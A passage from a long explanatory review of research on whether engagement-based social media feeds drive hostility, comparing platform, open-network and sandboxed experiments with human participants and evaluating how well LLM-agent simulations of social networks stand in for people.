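| Run by the platform | The company labels posts for a random group | Control, realism and scale | Needs the company's agreement |
| Open platform | People opt in to a modified app that shows labels | Realism and some control without a partnership | Interference, and difficult to build |

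They score each type as high, medium or low on nine properties. Ecological validity, meaning how closely the setting, the people and their behaviour match the real platform, matters most for choosing between a sandbox and a live network. Four others are how much researchers can control, how much they can observe, whether they can meet ethical and legal rules, and whether they can work independently of the platform. The last four are how many people they can reach, how little technical skill they need, how well they can prevent interference, and whether others can repeat the study.

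No type of study does well on everything. Surveys, controlled environments and simulations offer control, repeatability and protection from outside influences because the researchers have removed most of what makes a social network complicated. For the same reason, they score poorly on ecological validity. Experiments on live networks score well on ecological validity but poorly on the other three properties. Browser extensions fall in between on most properties.

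Experiments run by the platform have both high control and high ecological validity, so the trade-off between the two mainly affects people who don't own the network. Better research methods can soften it, and so could a law requiring platforms to run experiments for outsiders. Such a law would go beyond Article 40, which provides access to data.

The scores are the five researchers' own judgements, which they discussed and revised over about four months. They also calculated correlations between the properties, but these summarise the same judgements for just six types, so they are not independent evidence of a trade-off. Controlled environments score highly for preventing interference, which fits a person alone with a mock feed. But in a sandbox where participants answer one another, interference happens inside each network, and researchers avoid it only by comparing separate networks.

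### Open networks as a middle way

Condom-Tibau and colleagues favour a newer option, experiments on networks whose parts outsiders can replace. Their main example is Bluesky. On X, one company stores, ranks and moderates the posts and makes the app. Bluesky uses the AT Protocol, a public set of technical rules that lets separate programs do these jobs. One program can store a user's posts and follows while another chooses and orders the feed, a third attaches warning labels and a fourth displays the result. Anyone can write a new version of these programs, and users can switch to it without losing their account or contacts.

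Researchers can therefore replace the ranking without changing the rest of the network. They can choose from posts across the whole of Bluesky, whereas an extension on X mostly works with the few dozen posts that X has sent. They can follow public activity through a live stream of data, and a modified app can also record which posts people read but don't react to. People have to opt in, so researchers can ask for consent at that point. The Bluesky experiment by Brady and colleagues relied on this openness.

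Open-platform experiments are a middle way in that participants are real users in real conversations, while researchers control an important part of what they see. Condom-Tibau and colleagues score these experiments high on ecological validity but only medium on control and independence, because some parts of the platform remain closed and its terms of use still apply. They give low scores for ease of use and for preventing interference.

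Their plan for the warning-label experiment faces the same trade-off. The researchers would copy Bluesky's official app, add the labels and replace the parts that send data to the company. To protect people who had not consented, they would hide participants' new posts from everyone outside the study and only pretend to share the false posts that participants reposted. But friends outside the study could not reply to posts they never saw, so participants would no longer be using a normal social network.

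People can also use several feeds at once, which makes it harder to know which one influenced them. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed of academic papers, run by researchers on Bluesky. Its users gave 161,669 likes to posts that had appeared in the feed, but only 8,637 of those likes came within a minute of the user opening the feed. Some people may have read for longer, and others may have found the same posts elsewhere on Bluesky.

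The network is not guaranteed to stay open. A private company still maintains the main servers and develops the protocol, although projects such as Blacksky and Eurosky have begun to run parts of the system independently. Academics also relied on Twitter's free API until the company ended their free access.

An open network does not remove interference either. Participants in the Bluesky experiment read posts by authors whose other readers mostly had different feeds. In the invented example, such an experiment would measure the same 2 degrees as one on X. To measure the other 3, researchers would have to persuade a whole community to use one feed or start their own network.

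## What have sandboxed platforms with human users shown?

The model for this kind of research is an experiment on a music website. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied why hit songs do so much better than average ones and yet are so hard to predict. Nobody can rerun a real market to check whether the same song would become a hit again, so they built a small market and ran eight copies of it side by side.

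### Eight copies of one market

The experiment had 14,341 participants, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it. The software randomly assigned each visitor to an independent group or to one of eight "worlds". The independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs, while visitors in a world also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads, and no information passed between worlds.

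The study had two experiments with different layouts. In experiment 1, everyone saw the songs in a randomly ordered grid. In experiment 2, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, while the independent group saw a column in random order. The sorted column is a simple engagement-based ranking, in which downloads move a song up the list and a higher place can bring it more downloads.

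Salganik and colleagues calculated each song's share of all downloads and used the shares to measure two things. One was inequality, for which they used the Gini coefficient:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ| ÷ 2S

Here mᵢ and mⱼ are the shares of two songs, S is the number of songs, and the sum covers every pair in both orders. G is 0 if all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 if one song has nearly all the downloads. For two songs with 80% and 20% of the downloads, it is 0.3. The other measure was unpredictability, the average gap between a song's shares in two worlds. If a song has 8% of downloads in one world and 2% in another, the gap is 6 percentage points.

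In both experiments, songs' success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and a song's success varied more between worlds than chance differences between listeners would produce. Inequality and unpredictability were higher in experiment 2, which listed songs in order of popularity. Quality still had some effect, because the songs that the independent group liked best never did very badly in the worlds, and those it liked least never did extremely well. Almost any other result was possible.

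Comparing the two experiments is less reliable than comparing groups within each, because the researchers randomised people only within an experiment. Experiment 2 also moved popular songs to the top and made their download counts more noticeable at the same time. A further group with sorted songs but no counts would have shown the effect of position alone.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the counts so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not hold for the market as a whole. Researchers also replicated the original finding with people whose age, behaviour and tastes were quite different.

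Music Lab, as the site was called, tested a feedback loop like the one in the model by Germano and colleagues, though it had nothing to do with hostility. In that model, early reactions to a post move it to a better position, which brings it more reactions. Parallel worlds make the loop visible because each world's history depends only on the people in it.

### How researchers build and run a closed network

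Most researchers recruit through a paid survey panel and invite people to try out a new social media app. This cover story keeps participants from guessing the hypothesis, but many recruits withdraw because they are reluctant to install an unknown app. In the curiosity study described below, 2,218 people completed the main task within a day, but 3,580 others gave up their places.

An empty network is dull, so researchers write the first posts themselves. They may schedule more to appear later, or add accounts run by software. They then choose how to order the feed. *Yourfeed*, a tool that Epstein and Lin (2022) released for this purpose, orders the feed in the following steps.

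1. The researcher uploads collections of posts and defines the groups to compare.
2. The software assigns each visitor to a group at random and gathers the posts for that group.
3. A ranking algorithm puts the posts in order. The default order is random, but researchers can upload any rule they like.
4. The software adds numbers of likes and shares, which can be invented or can come from other participants. Researchers can also leave them out.
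5. The participant scrolls through the feed, and then answers a survey.

Researchers who run their own platform can record much more than likes. Yourfeed measures dwell time, the number of seconds each post is visible on the screen. In a pilot with 876 people, participants spent the most time on the top post and the least on the bottom one. Unlike a count of reactions, such records show which posts people saw and ignored.

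Researchers can obtain consent more easily on a sandboxed platform than on a public network, but they often still deceive participants to some extent. The consent form for the curiosity study told people that software had generated some of the content, "just like on any other social media platform", but not that every other account they would meet was a bot. Researchers who mislead participants normally have to debrief them, explaining afterwards what they concealed and why.

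Yourfeed's posts have no authors and its share button sends nothing to anyone, but newer tools add this social side. *VIRENA* (Hoes, Klüser and Gilardi, 2026) describes a platform that imitates Instagram, Facebook, Reddit, X, WhatsApp and Messenger. Several people can use it together, along with software agents. Researchers can vary the posts, the displayed number of likes, the available reactions and the agents' personalities. They can also vary moderation, for example by comparing deletion with a warning, or a fast moderator with a slow one. Participants gather in a waiting room, and the software assigns the whole room to one condition. Experiments in which people can influence one another need this group-level randomisation.

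VIRENA can't yet test the main claim about feeds because its October 2026 version shows posts in a fixed or random order. Engagement-based ranking is planned. *TWON social media* (2026) describes a platform that can compare ranking strategies, but its developers had compared them only in a simulation with 54 software agents. Their three studies with people examined disinformation (272 participants), science communication (1,200) and software that rewrites toxic comments (574).

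### Strangers from opposite parties

The experiments on people have mostly tested other features of social media. Combs, Tierney and colleagues (*Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*, 2023) tested whether anonymous conversation with a political opponent makes people more or less hostile. They recruited Democrats and Republicans through YouGov in early 2020 and invited some of them to test an app called DiscussIt. The app paired each person with a supporter of the other party to discuss immigration or gun control, and asked for 14 replies within a week. A control group wrote an essay on the same topics.

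Several days later, everyone took a survey, supposedly about health, that repeated 21 earlier questions about the chosen issue and the two parties. Polarisation fell by 0.22 standard deviations more among people who had chatted than in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.41). The change was clearest in views on the issue, at 0.19. Affective polarisation fell by an estimated 0.14, but the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.33, so the experiment doesn't establish that people came to like the other party more.

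These figures apply to people who completed at least ten exchanges. The researchers estimated them by comparing the control group with everyone invited to chat, then adjusting for invitees who never took part. Suppose 60% of those invited complete the conversation, and polarisation in the whole invited group falls by 0.13. If the invitation has no effect on the other 40%, the effect on those who took part is 0.13 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.22. The adjustment is sound, but it doesn't estimate the effect on people who would never agree to such a conversation.

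The app also showed some participants their partner's true party, showed others that the partner belonged to their own party, and gave the rest no information. The estimated effects were 0.25, 0.26 and 0.15 respectively, but the groups were too small to show whether these differ. Republicans seemed to change more than Democrats (0.38 against 0.09), but that gap could be due to chance.

DiscussIt had no feed, no ranking and no audience. Participants could like a message, but their partner never saw the like. The experiment is therefore good evidence that arguing with a stranger online need not make people more polarised, even when both are anonymous. It didn't vary the size of the audience, so it can't show whether public feeds go wrong because people perform for an audience, though Combs and colleagues think that conversations might well differ in larger groups.

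### Rewarding a different kind of post

Two later experiments from researchers at Duke and elsewhere changed what a platform encourages. *Designing Social Media to Promote Productive Political Dialogue* (van Loon, Katta and colleagues, 2024) studied features that give users status, using a purpose-built network populated partly by bots. Duke University's list of one team member's work, *Christopher Andrew Bail*, describes a revised version from July 2026 with 1,043 American participants, which aimed to find out whether a platform's design can promote open-minded political dialogue.

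The curiosity study used the same kind of platform. Neubrander, Reiter-Haas and colleagues (2026), in *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?*, recruited 2,282 American adults just before the 2024 presidential election. Each spent 15 minutes discussing energy and climate with six bots, which included a Republican fitness coach and a Democratic climate scientist. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the app:

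- an ordinary version, with the prompt "What's on your mind?" and a like button
- a version called Curio, with the same buttons but with instructions to ask questions and "spark curiosity"
- Curio with a new prompt, "What are you curious about?", and a "Thought-provoking" button in place of the like button

| Outcome | Ordinary | Curio | Curio with new prompt and button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a question mark | 52% | 74.7% | 79% |
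| Average toxicity score of posts (0–1) | 0.043 | 0.028 | 0.030 |
| Comments per person | 4.64 | 4.11 | 4.08 |
| Reactions per person | 4.56 | 4.38 | 3.98 |

The rise in questions is large but not surprising, because the researchers paid participants and asked them for questions. The rise did not extend to comments, and about 10% of them contained a question mark in every version. Posts became less toxic, but they were hardly toxic to begin with, and the toxicity of comments did not change. People enjoyed all three versions about equally, and their intellectual humility (willingness to accept that they might be wrong) did not change.

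Neubrander and colleagues predicted that the curious versions would draw more comments and reactions, but found that they drew fewer. They suggest that people may have written fewer but more thoughtful contributions, since total writing time stayed about the same. A simpler explanation is possible for the results in the new button's column, because people may like many posts that they wouldn't call thought-provoking.

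If curious posts draw fewer quick reactions, for whatever reason, an engagement-based feed that counts those reactions will rank them lower. Neubrander and colleagues give this warning but did not test it, because they did not vary the ranking.

### A few partisans in a small town

In the curiosity study, people wrote only 8% of the posts and comments. Magpie Social, by contrast, was a network of real people who talked to one another for three days. Alister, Ransom and colleagues built it for *The impact of engagement and partisan influence campaigns* (2025), using Mastodon, free software for running a social network, and cut it off from other Mastodon servers. Participants went by names such as HappyKangaroo and saw a reverse-chronological feed. The researchers paid them to spend at least 30 minutes a day there, mainly discussing transgender rights, climate change, AI, and Israel and Palestine.

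The experiment had three versions. In one, participants talked among themselves. In the other two, the researchers secretly ran six accounts that published 100 posts in total, with standard left-wing arguments in one version and right-wing arguments in the other. The accounts never insulted anyone or answered replies, and their posts made up less than 5% of all posts.

The 311 people who finished answered 48 questions about their beliefs before and after the experiment. Compared with the group that had no secret accounts, people exposed to the right-wing accounts ended up 1.3 points further right on a 100-point scale. They also rated agreement among Americans 4.6 points lower. The left-wing accounts had no detectable effect on beliefs. The estimated drop in perceived agreement was almost as large for these accounts, at 4.3 points, but narrowly missed statistical significance, so the results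 are not good evidence that only right-wing accounts make the country seem divided.

The engagement results are more useful for understanding feeds. Posts by the secret accounts received 43% more engagement than posts by participants. The right-wing accounts drew 62% more replies than participants, perhaps because the group leaned left and wanted to argue. But when participants took a clear political position, their posts received about as much engagement as the secret accounts' posts. Everyone on Magpie had a chronological feed, so the difference cannot have come from an algorithm showing political posts to more people.

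The secret accounts may also have changed how everyone else wrote. Participants in the right-wing version wrote more political posts than those in the version without secret accounts, and there was much less friendly small talk. Researchers build closed networks to observe indirect effects like this.

Magpie also shows how hard such effects are to establish. Alister and colleagues had only one network for each version and ran the three in different weeks. A friendly or quarrelsome participant, or a particular week's news, could have influenced a whole network. The share of recruits who finished also varied, from 58% in the version without secret accounts to 73% in the right-wing one.

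The paper's statistics treat the participants as independent. If just 1% of the variation in their beliefs came from differences between networks, with about 104 people in each, the effective sample would be 311 ÷ (1 + 103 × 0.01) = 153, roughly half the actual one. The margin of error would grow by about 40%, and the 1.3-point shift in beliefs would no longer be statistically significant. Alister and colleagues reasonably call their results preliminary.

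### More partisan recommendations

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the studies on politics, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They tested the theory that platforms trap people in "filter bubbles" by recommending videos that match their existing politics. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real videos and recommendations from YouTube, then made the recommendations more balanced or more one-sided. Nearly 9,000 people took part in four experiments.

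*Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, a University of Pennsylvania study by Liu and colleagues, found that more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before they answered questions about their views.

A sandbox suits this question better than most because people often watch strangers' videos alone, so an artificial video site loses less of the normal experience than an artificial Facebook would. But 23 minutes is a short time to change anyone's politics. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in an earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, that academic experiments can feasibly detect only effects above a certain size. The result is evidence against the idea that a single session of one-sided videos radicalises people, but much weaker evidence about the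 effects of watching them for years.

### Which experiments changed the ranking?

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Did they vary engagement-based ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Music Lab, experiment 2 | Songs sorted by downloads, or in random order without counts | Yes, in a simple form |
| DiscussIt | Conversation or essay, and party labels | No, there was no feed |
| van Loon and colleagues | Features that give users status | No |
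| Curiosity study | Instructions, prompt and reaction button | No |
| Magpie | Secret partisan accounts | No, every feed was chronological |
| YouTube-like site | Political slant of recommendations | No, they varied slant and not the weight of engagement |

Only Music Lab compared a ranking by engagement with an order that ignored it, and it ranked songs. No published experiment appears to have given people on separate closed networks either an engagement-based or a chronological feed and then compared how hostile the networks became. Since 2022, researchers could have used Yourfeed to test how the ranking affects readers. Epstein and Lin sketched a suitable design in which one group's feed ranks posts by shares, another's ranks them by dwell time, and each group has ten parallel worlds.

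The nearest substitutes come from Bluesky, where Brady and colleagues compared ranking rules directly, but not on separate networks. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that engagement-based ranking affects what people see more reliably than what they do, at least within two months. A closed network in which everyone had the same ranking would be a better test of how ranking affects what people do.

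Another team has applied Music Lab's method to a news feed on Bluesky. In an experiment that began in June 2026, it assigned users to nine parallel worlds, three for each of three ranking rules. One rule favours posts with more reactions. The other two favour posts with more reactions per view, which reduces the advantage of posts that many people have already seen. The team expected about 9,000 users, or roughly 1,000 per world. The main outcomes are how concentrated attention becomes, how much the worlds diverge, and the quality and use of the feed. Hostility is not a main outcome. Users still see reactions from all of Bluesky, so the worlds are less separate than Music Lab's were.

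### What a small, temporary network leaves out

Some differences between a sandbox and a real network would make an engagement-based feed look less harmful than it is. Ranking can strongly affect what people see only if there are many more posts than they will read. Magpie's participants wrote about 2,000 posts in three days, or fewer than 700 a day. Someone who viewed 267 a day, the average on Facebook in the 2020 experiment on like-minded sources, would have seen about 40% of all posts, however they were ranked.

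Suppose 6% of posts are toxic. If a person reads 40% of all posts, toxic posts can make up at most 15% of what that person sees, even if an algorithm ranks them all first, because there are no more to show. If the person reads only 1% of all posts, the same algorithm could fill the entire feed with toxic posts. Small networks also tend to start calm. Researchers often write the first posts and leave out abuse for ethical reasons, so there may be little hostility for an algorithm to promote.

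Short stays on a platform cause a similar problem. People need time to learn which of their posts get likes, but participants in the curiosity study wrote fewer than 1.4 posts each on average, so most had no second post in which to apply anything they had learned from the first. Three days on Magpie would be better, but likes had such a small effect on the next day's outrage in Brady and colleagues' Twitter study that a sandbox study could easily miss it.

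The participants have no reputation to build or lose. Bor and Petersen found that many hostile people want status, which participants have little reason to seek under a pseudonym on a network that will soon close. However, they may also feel free to be rude because they will never meet again. The platforms also lack the politicians, journalists and professional agitators who, the Twitter audit suggested, account for much of what an algorithm promotes.

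Paying participants makes some outcomes nearly meaningless. If researchers pay people to stay for 15 minutes, they can't tell from the time spent whether those people would have left a calmer feed. Magpie's participants could stay longer than required, and on nearly a quarter of daily visits they stayed for 45 minutes or more without extra pay. Several asked to keep using the network afterwards. But people ordinarily choose which networks to join, and those who would find a political discussion group unbearable never appear in the data.

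Knowing that researchers are watching may make people more polite or more obedient. A cover story and a disguised survey, like those in the DiscussIt experiment, reduce this problem, but they can't remove it when the treatment includes instructions, as in the curiosity study. Alister and colleagues asked people to behave naturally but also warned everyone that some users might have a hidden agenda, which may have made participants more suspicious of partisan posts than they would be elsewhere.

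### Testing a mechanism without measuring its size

In 1969 the sociologist Morris Zelditch argued that researchers don't need an army in the laboratory to test a theory about one feature of armies, such as how people obey orders. Researchers can defend sandboxed platforms in the same way. Experiments on these platforms test whether a mechanism can operate when the conditions for it are present, but don't estimate how strongly it operates on X or Facebook.

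This is a good defence of Music Lab. The claim that visible popularity can create more popularity doesn't depend on the songs or the teenagers, and it is hard to explain in any other way why the eight worlds had different hits. The defence works less well for experiments that find no effect. A mechanism may fail to appear in a sandbox because it doesn't exist, or because the researchers left out something it needs, such as an audience that participants care about.

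Some researchers suggest that effects are probably larger on real networks than on sandboxed platforms. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in markets with advertising and critics. Alister and colleagues argue similarly that real influence campaigns last for months and are free to insult people. Both may be right, but artificial settings can also produce exaggerated results. In the Yourfeed pilot, participants shared 7.7% of posts, compared with 32.5% in an earlier survey that showed posts one at a time. The two groups were not randomly assigned, but the gap is so large that the format probably explains part of it. DiscussIt required participants to exchange more messages than most political opponents ever do, which may have made the effect larger than it would be on an ordinary network.

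Cost is a further reason not to use sandboxes to measure small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rankings, researchers need roughly this many people for each:

people per ranking = (16 ÷ d²) × (1 + (network size − 1) × ρ)

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, and ρ is again the share of variation between networks. With networks of 50 people and a ρ of 5%, detecting an effect of 0.2 would require about 2,800 people in 55 networks. Paying them Magpie's maximum of $38.25 each would cost about $106,000. Detecting an effect of 0.03, the size that Stray and colleagues found on real platforms, would require about 123,000 people in nearly 2,500 networks, at a cost of $4.7 million.

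## Can simulated users replace people in a sandbox?

An experiment on separate networks may need more than 100,000 people for each ranking if the ranking's effect is small. Some researchers therefore fill the network with LLM agents, simulated users whose posts and reactions come from a large language model. Agents are cheap, and researchers can show them any amount of abuse without harming anyone. Researchers can also restart the same network with a different feed, but establishing whether the results apply to people at all is much harder.

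### How a simulation runs

Most simulations of a social network follow the same steps.

1. **Personas.** The researchers write a description of each user, often based on a real person's survey answers. It may include age, religion, hobbies, party and opinions.
2. **Feed.** At each step, the program picks an agent and sends the model its persona with a list of posts. The list usually shows how many likes and shares each post has, and the model may also get a record of the agent's recent actions.
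3. **Choice.** The model replies with an action, such as writing a post, liking or sharing one, following its author or doing nothing.
4. **Update.** The program adds the new posts, links and likes to the network, where other agents can see them.

A separate piece of ordinary code selects and ranks the posts in each feed. Researchers can change this ranking rule, run the same population again and compare the two networks.

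The model produces what the user described in its persona might plausibly do, without getting angry at a post itself, so the wording of the instructions matters. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated 558 users of Weibo, a Chinese network similar to X. Telling the agents which reactions were typical on Weibo changed how they reacted. The researchers warn that leaving this information out doesn't create a neutral baseline, because the model has default tendencies.

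### A simple network that still splits

The best-known simulation of this kind challenges the idea that ranking is the main problem. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) created 500 agents with personas from the American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose their actions. During the 10,000-step simulation, agents could post about news stories, repost other agents' posts and follow one another. Each feed had ten posts, five from accounts the agent followed and five popular ones from accounts it didn't follow.

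Three familiar problems appeared in all or nearly all of the five runs.

- **Partisan clusters.** Only about 8% of links crossed party lines. (The paper reports this as an E–I index of −0.84, where −1 means that no links cross and 0 means that half do.)
- **Concentrated attention.** The top 10% of users had 75% to 80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts.
- **An advantage for extreme users.** More partisan agents had slightly more followers, with an average correlation of 0.11, and slightly more reposts, at 0.09.

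The evidence for the last problem is weak. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers, and in one of the five runs the correlation was only 0.01.

The researchers then tested six remedies, in more extreme forms than a company would probably accept. The first four changed only the five posts from strangers.

| Remedy | Followers of the most popular agent (203 originally) | Main results |
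|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' newest posts first | 56 | Attention much less concentrated, clusters no weaker, larger advantage for extreme users |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | Attention somewhat less concentrated, no measurable effect on the other problems |
| Favour posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | 168 | Much smaller advantage for extreme users, cross-party links up to about 13%, attention slightly more concentrated overall |
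| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | Little change in the three problems, more follows and reposts |
| Hide biographies | 192 | Little change |

The chronological feed did the most to spread attention. The Gini coefficient, the measure of inequality used in Music Lab, fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. Newest-first ordering breaks the feedback loop that helped create Music Lab's hits. But the chronological feed also strengthened the link between extremity and influence. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when popular ones no longer fill the feed, though they did not test this.

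### Is ranking the root cause?

Larooij and Törnberg argue that partisan clusters may result from how networks grow. Users repost what suits their politics, their followers discover new accounts through those reposts, and the accounts they then follow determine what they see next. If this is right, a platform could change how it ranks posts and still have partisan clusters.

The paper overstates its result when it says these problems arose without recommendation algorithms. Half of the original feed consisted of popular posts from strangers, which is a simple form of engagement-based ranking. The chronological version is the better test. The clusters survived in that version, which supports the paper's argument, but attention became far less concentrated, so ranking caused much of that concentration in the simulation.

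The simulation also provides little evidence about hostility. It measured who followed and reposted whom, and how partisan those agents were, but not whether their posts were insulting. Agents could not reply to one another either, although replies are the reaction most likely to push hostile posts up X's feed. An engagement-based feed could still make people see more hostility, even if Larooij and Törnberg are right about clusters.

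### Partisanship written into the personas

A later paper, *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026), raises a more serious doubt. It used the same simulation to test how much the personas had shaped the results. When a survey respondent had rated a group or politician at 10 degrees or below on a feeling thermometer, the persona described the agent as hating them. At 90 or above, it described the agent as loving them. People may hardly think about these subjects except when a survey asks, but the model receives their answers as instructions every time it acts.

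The agents were too partisan before they had interacted with anyone. The gap between how warmly they rated the two parties was 15 points wider than in the survey answers used to build their personas. Every Democratic and Republican agent described members of the other party as hypocritical, selfish and mean.

With full personas, almost no links crossed party lines. The researchers then removed the lists of loves and hates, the agent's party and its past vote, one after another, leaving its ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and the issues it considered important. Removing the first two items caused the largest change, and the share of cross-party links approached the 21.5% that another study had found among American legislators on Twitter. Removing the same information only from the public biographies that other agents read had little effect, so the division came mainly from each agent's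 private instructions.

No version of the simulation matched all the human data. For instance, once Democratic agents followed enough Republicans to match real users, their feelings about the parties were less polarised than in the survey. Michailidis and colleagues conclude that matching one real-world figure doesn't show that a simulation is realistic.

If a persona tells an agent to hate the other party, the agent may refuse to follow that party's supporters whatever the feed contains. The six remedies may therefore have failed because the personas' instructions were too strong, which weakens the case that changing the feed can't break up partisan clusters. Researchers could check this by testing the remedies again with milder personas.

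Another simulation suggests that recommendations do increase polarisation. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues (2026) had 100 agents discuss remote work. They measured polarisation as the variance of the agents' opinions on a scale from −1 to 1, so it would be 1 if half the agents stood at each extreme. Polarisation reached 0.64 without recommendations. Recommending users with shared connections or similar opinions raised it by 0.05 to 0.12. Part of the increase arose because agents with recommendations read more posts. When the researchers compared networks after equal numbers of posts, the increase was 0.04 to 0.08.

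These recommendations did not depend on engagement, so the study doesn't directly contradict Larooij and Törnberg. It also shows how a model's tendencies can influence the outcome. In separate tests, a message from the other side made agents move further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. If people do this less often, the simulation will exaggerate polarisation under any feed that exposes users to the other side.

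### Promoting news to 13,835 agents

Researchers can also use agents to choose which ideas to try on people. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) used them in November to choose among ways of increasing exposure to reliable news. The 13,835 agents they analysed had a stated age, gender and education, but no stated politics or interests. At each of 20 steps, an agent received 40 real tweets and could like, comment on or repost them, or follow their authors.

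| Feed | News reactions per agent per step | News as a share of all reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.23 | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 0.36 | 12.0% |
| Two added, shown as posts by celebrities | 0.35 | 15.0% |
| Two added and placed first and third | 1.62 | 40.8% |

Moving news to the top of the feed appears by far the most effective change, but this may be due more to how the model handles position than to news itself. In the unchanged feed, 70% of reactions went to the first three posts, and the top post got the same engagement whether or not it was news. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, whereas the model receives all 40 posts at once and tends to give more weight to some positions in a long text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the size of this effect should be interpreted with caution.

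They checked the added posts against a human experiment on YouTube by Yu and colleagues. In that experiment, news rose by 12 percentage points as a share of people's recommendations and by 16.3 points as a share of what they watched, a ratio of 1.36. The ratio for agents was 1.33 with two added posts and 1.11 with four.

The match doesn't clearly show that the agents simulate people well, since an agent that reacted to posts at random would have a ratio of 1 because news would make up the same share of its reactions as of its feed. The two studies also measured different outcomes. Yu and colleagues counted videos watched, while Li and colleagues counted likes, comments, reposts and follows. No comparable human study exists for the celebrity posts or for moving news to the top.

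All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which was an old model by November 2026. A newer model might respond differently to the order of posts, but a large test on individuals has shown that newer models don't automatically imitate people better.

### Too little variety, and too many effects

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compares people's answers with those of simulated versions of them. The researchers built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a model that person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then put new questions to both, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, including willingness to share misinformation. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.20. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person. GPT-5 and Gemini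 3 Pro did no better overall than the older GPT-4.1.

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls this the "average persona" problem. It matters because unusual people have a lot of influence on feeds. In the Bluesky experiment, a small minority accounted for most reactions to toxic posts. A population of typical users might lack such a minority, leaving an engagement-based feed little outrage to learn from. Agents can also be stereotypes, differing too much between groups and too little within them.

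Small changes in presentation can also alter the results. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, with the same persona written either as a paragraph or as a bulleted list. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list. The gap was about 36 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 point with DeepSeek-V3.2, so a researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have missed the problem.

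Their simulated social network was more stable. Agents' memory length made no significant difference, but showing ten posts instead of five raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 54.2% to 56.8%. That change is small, but so are many real effects of feeds.

A model may also reproduce findings from its training data. The digital twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a famous version of the experiment but not in a new one. Peng, Gui and colleagues think the published result had probably leaked into the training data. Papers about outrage and echo chambers are public too, so an agent may behave like a polarised user because its model was trained on descriptions of such users.

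Successful replications are hard to interpret. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in dozens of published psychology experiments, often with larger effects than in people. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, report that simulations also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none, depending on the model. If a model produces an effect about as often when people don't show it as when they do, its positive results are almost no evidence that people would show the effect.

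### What would convincing validation look like?

Many researchers have tested simulated users by judging whether they seem believable. Larooij and Törnberg's review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), found that 15 of 35 papers used only subjective judgements of this kind. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) instead compares simulated comments with what the same users actually wrote. This is a better test, but a model can imitate someone's style and still fail to predict how a new feed would affect them.

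In a convincing test, researchers would publish the simulated effect of a new ranking before running the experiment on people, so the results could not be in the model's training data. Li and colleagues recommend this order for future work. Such tests are rare. Hullman and colleagues cite a review in which only one of 53 studies compared models with people on new material.

The model's errors must also be unrelated to the feature under study. If agents overstate hostility by 10 points under both an engagement-based feed and a chronological one, the difference between the feeds is still correct. But if they overstate it by 10 points under the engagement-based feed and 4 under the chronological one, the simulation adds a false effect of 6 points, which a check of average accuracy can't rule out.

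Researchers can correct such errors if they also have data from people. In its simplest form, the method is:

corrected effect = effect in all agents + (effect in people − effect in matching agents)

If the effect is 12 points in a large simulation, but in a smaller sample it is 5 points in people and 11 in the agents matched to them, the corrected effect is 12 + (5 − 11) = 6 points. Hullman and colleagues explain that this calibration can give more precise results than the human sample alone, provided its assumptions hold and the model predicts people reasonably well.

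One assumption is that the observations are independent, but they aren't when users read and answer one another. To calibrate a claim about whole networks, researchers would need results from several human networks under each ranking. Nobody appears to have published that experiment, so simulations can't yet replace it, though they can help researchers choose which rankings to test.

How much checking a simulation needs depends on the claim it is used to support. Ye and colleagues would accept modest checks for a simulation that only suggests hypotheses, but would require much more for causal claims and the most for policy advice. Larooij and Törnberg reasonably call their findings a starting point for further inquiry, but their simulation is not enough to support their suggestion that platforms may need a fundamental redesign.

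### When AI agents are the real users

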